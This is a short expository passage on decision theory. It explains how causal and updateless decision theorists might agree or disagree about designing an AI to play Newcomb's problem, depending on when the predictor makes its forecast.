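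People who disagree about rationality can often work together on the constructive question. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that whichever of CDT, EDT and UDT is correct, it will usually be irrational to build an AI that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor examines the AI after its designer has finished, even a causal decision theorist will see that the design causes the forecast and prefer an AI that takes one box. A LessWrong commenter proposed dropping the vocabulary of decision theory in such cases and stating which outcomes an algorithm produces under which conditions. UDT's most technical results already have this form.

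Such statements do not specify which outcomes the designer should count. Suppose the predictor made its forecast before the design work began, by studying the designer's habits. A causal theorist will regard the contents of the boxes as fixed and build an AI that takes both boxes, while someone who accepts UDT will build one that takes only the large box. The two can agree on how each program would behave and how often each type of designer has found the large box full. To choose between the programs, they still have to decide whether to count a million dollars that the design did not cause.
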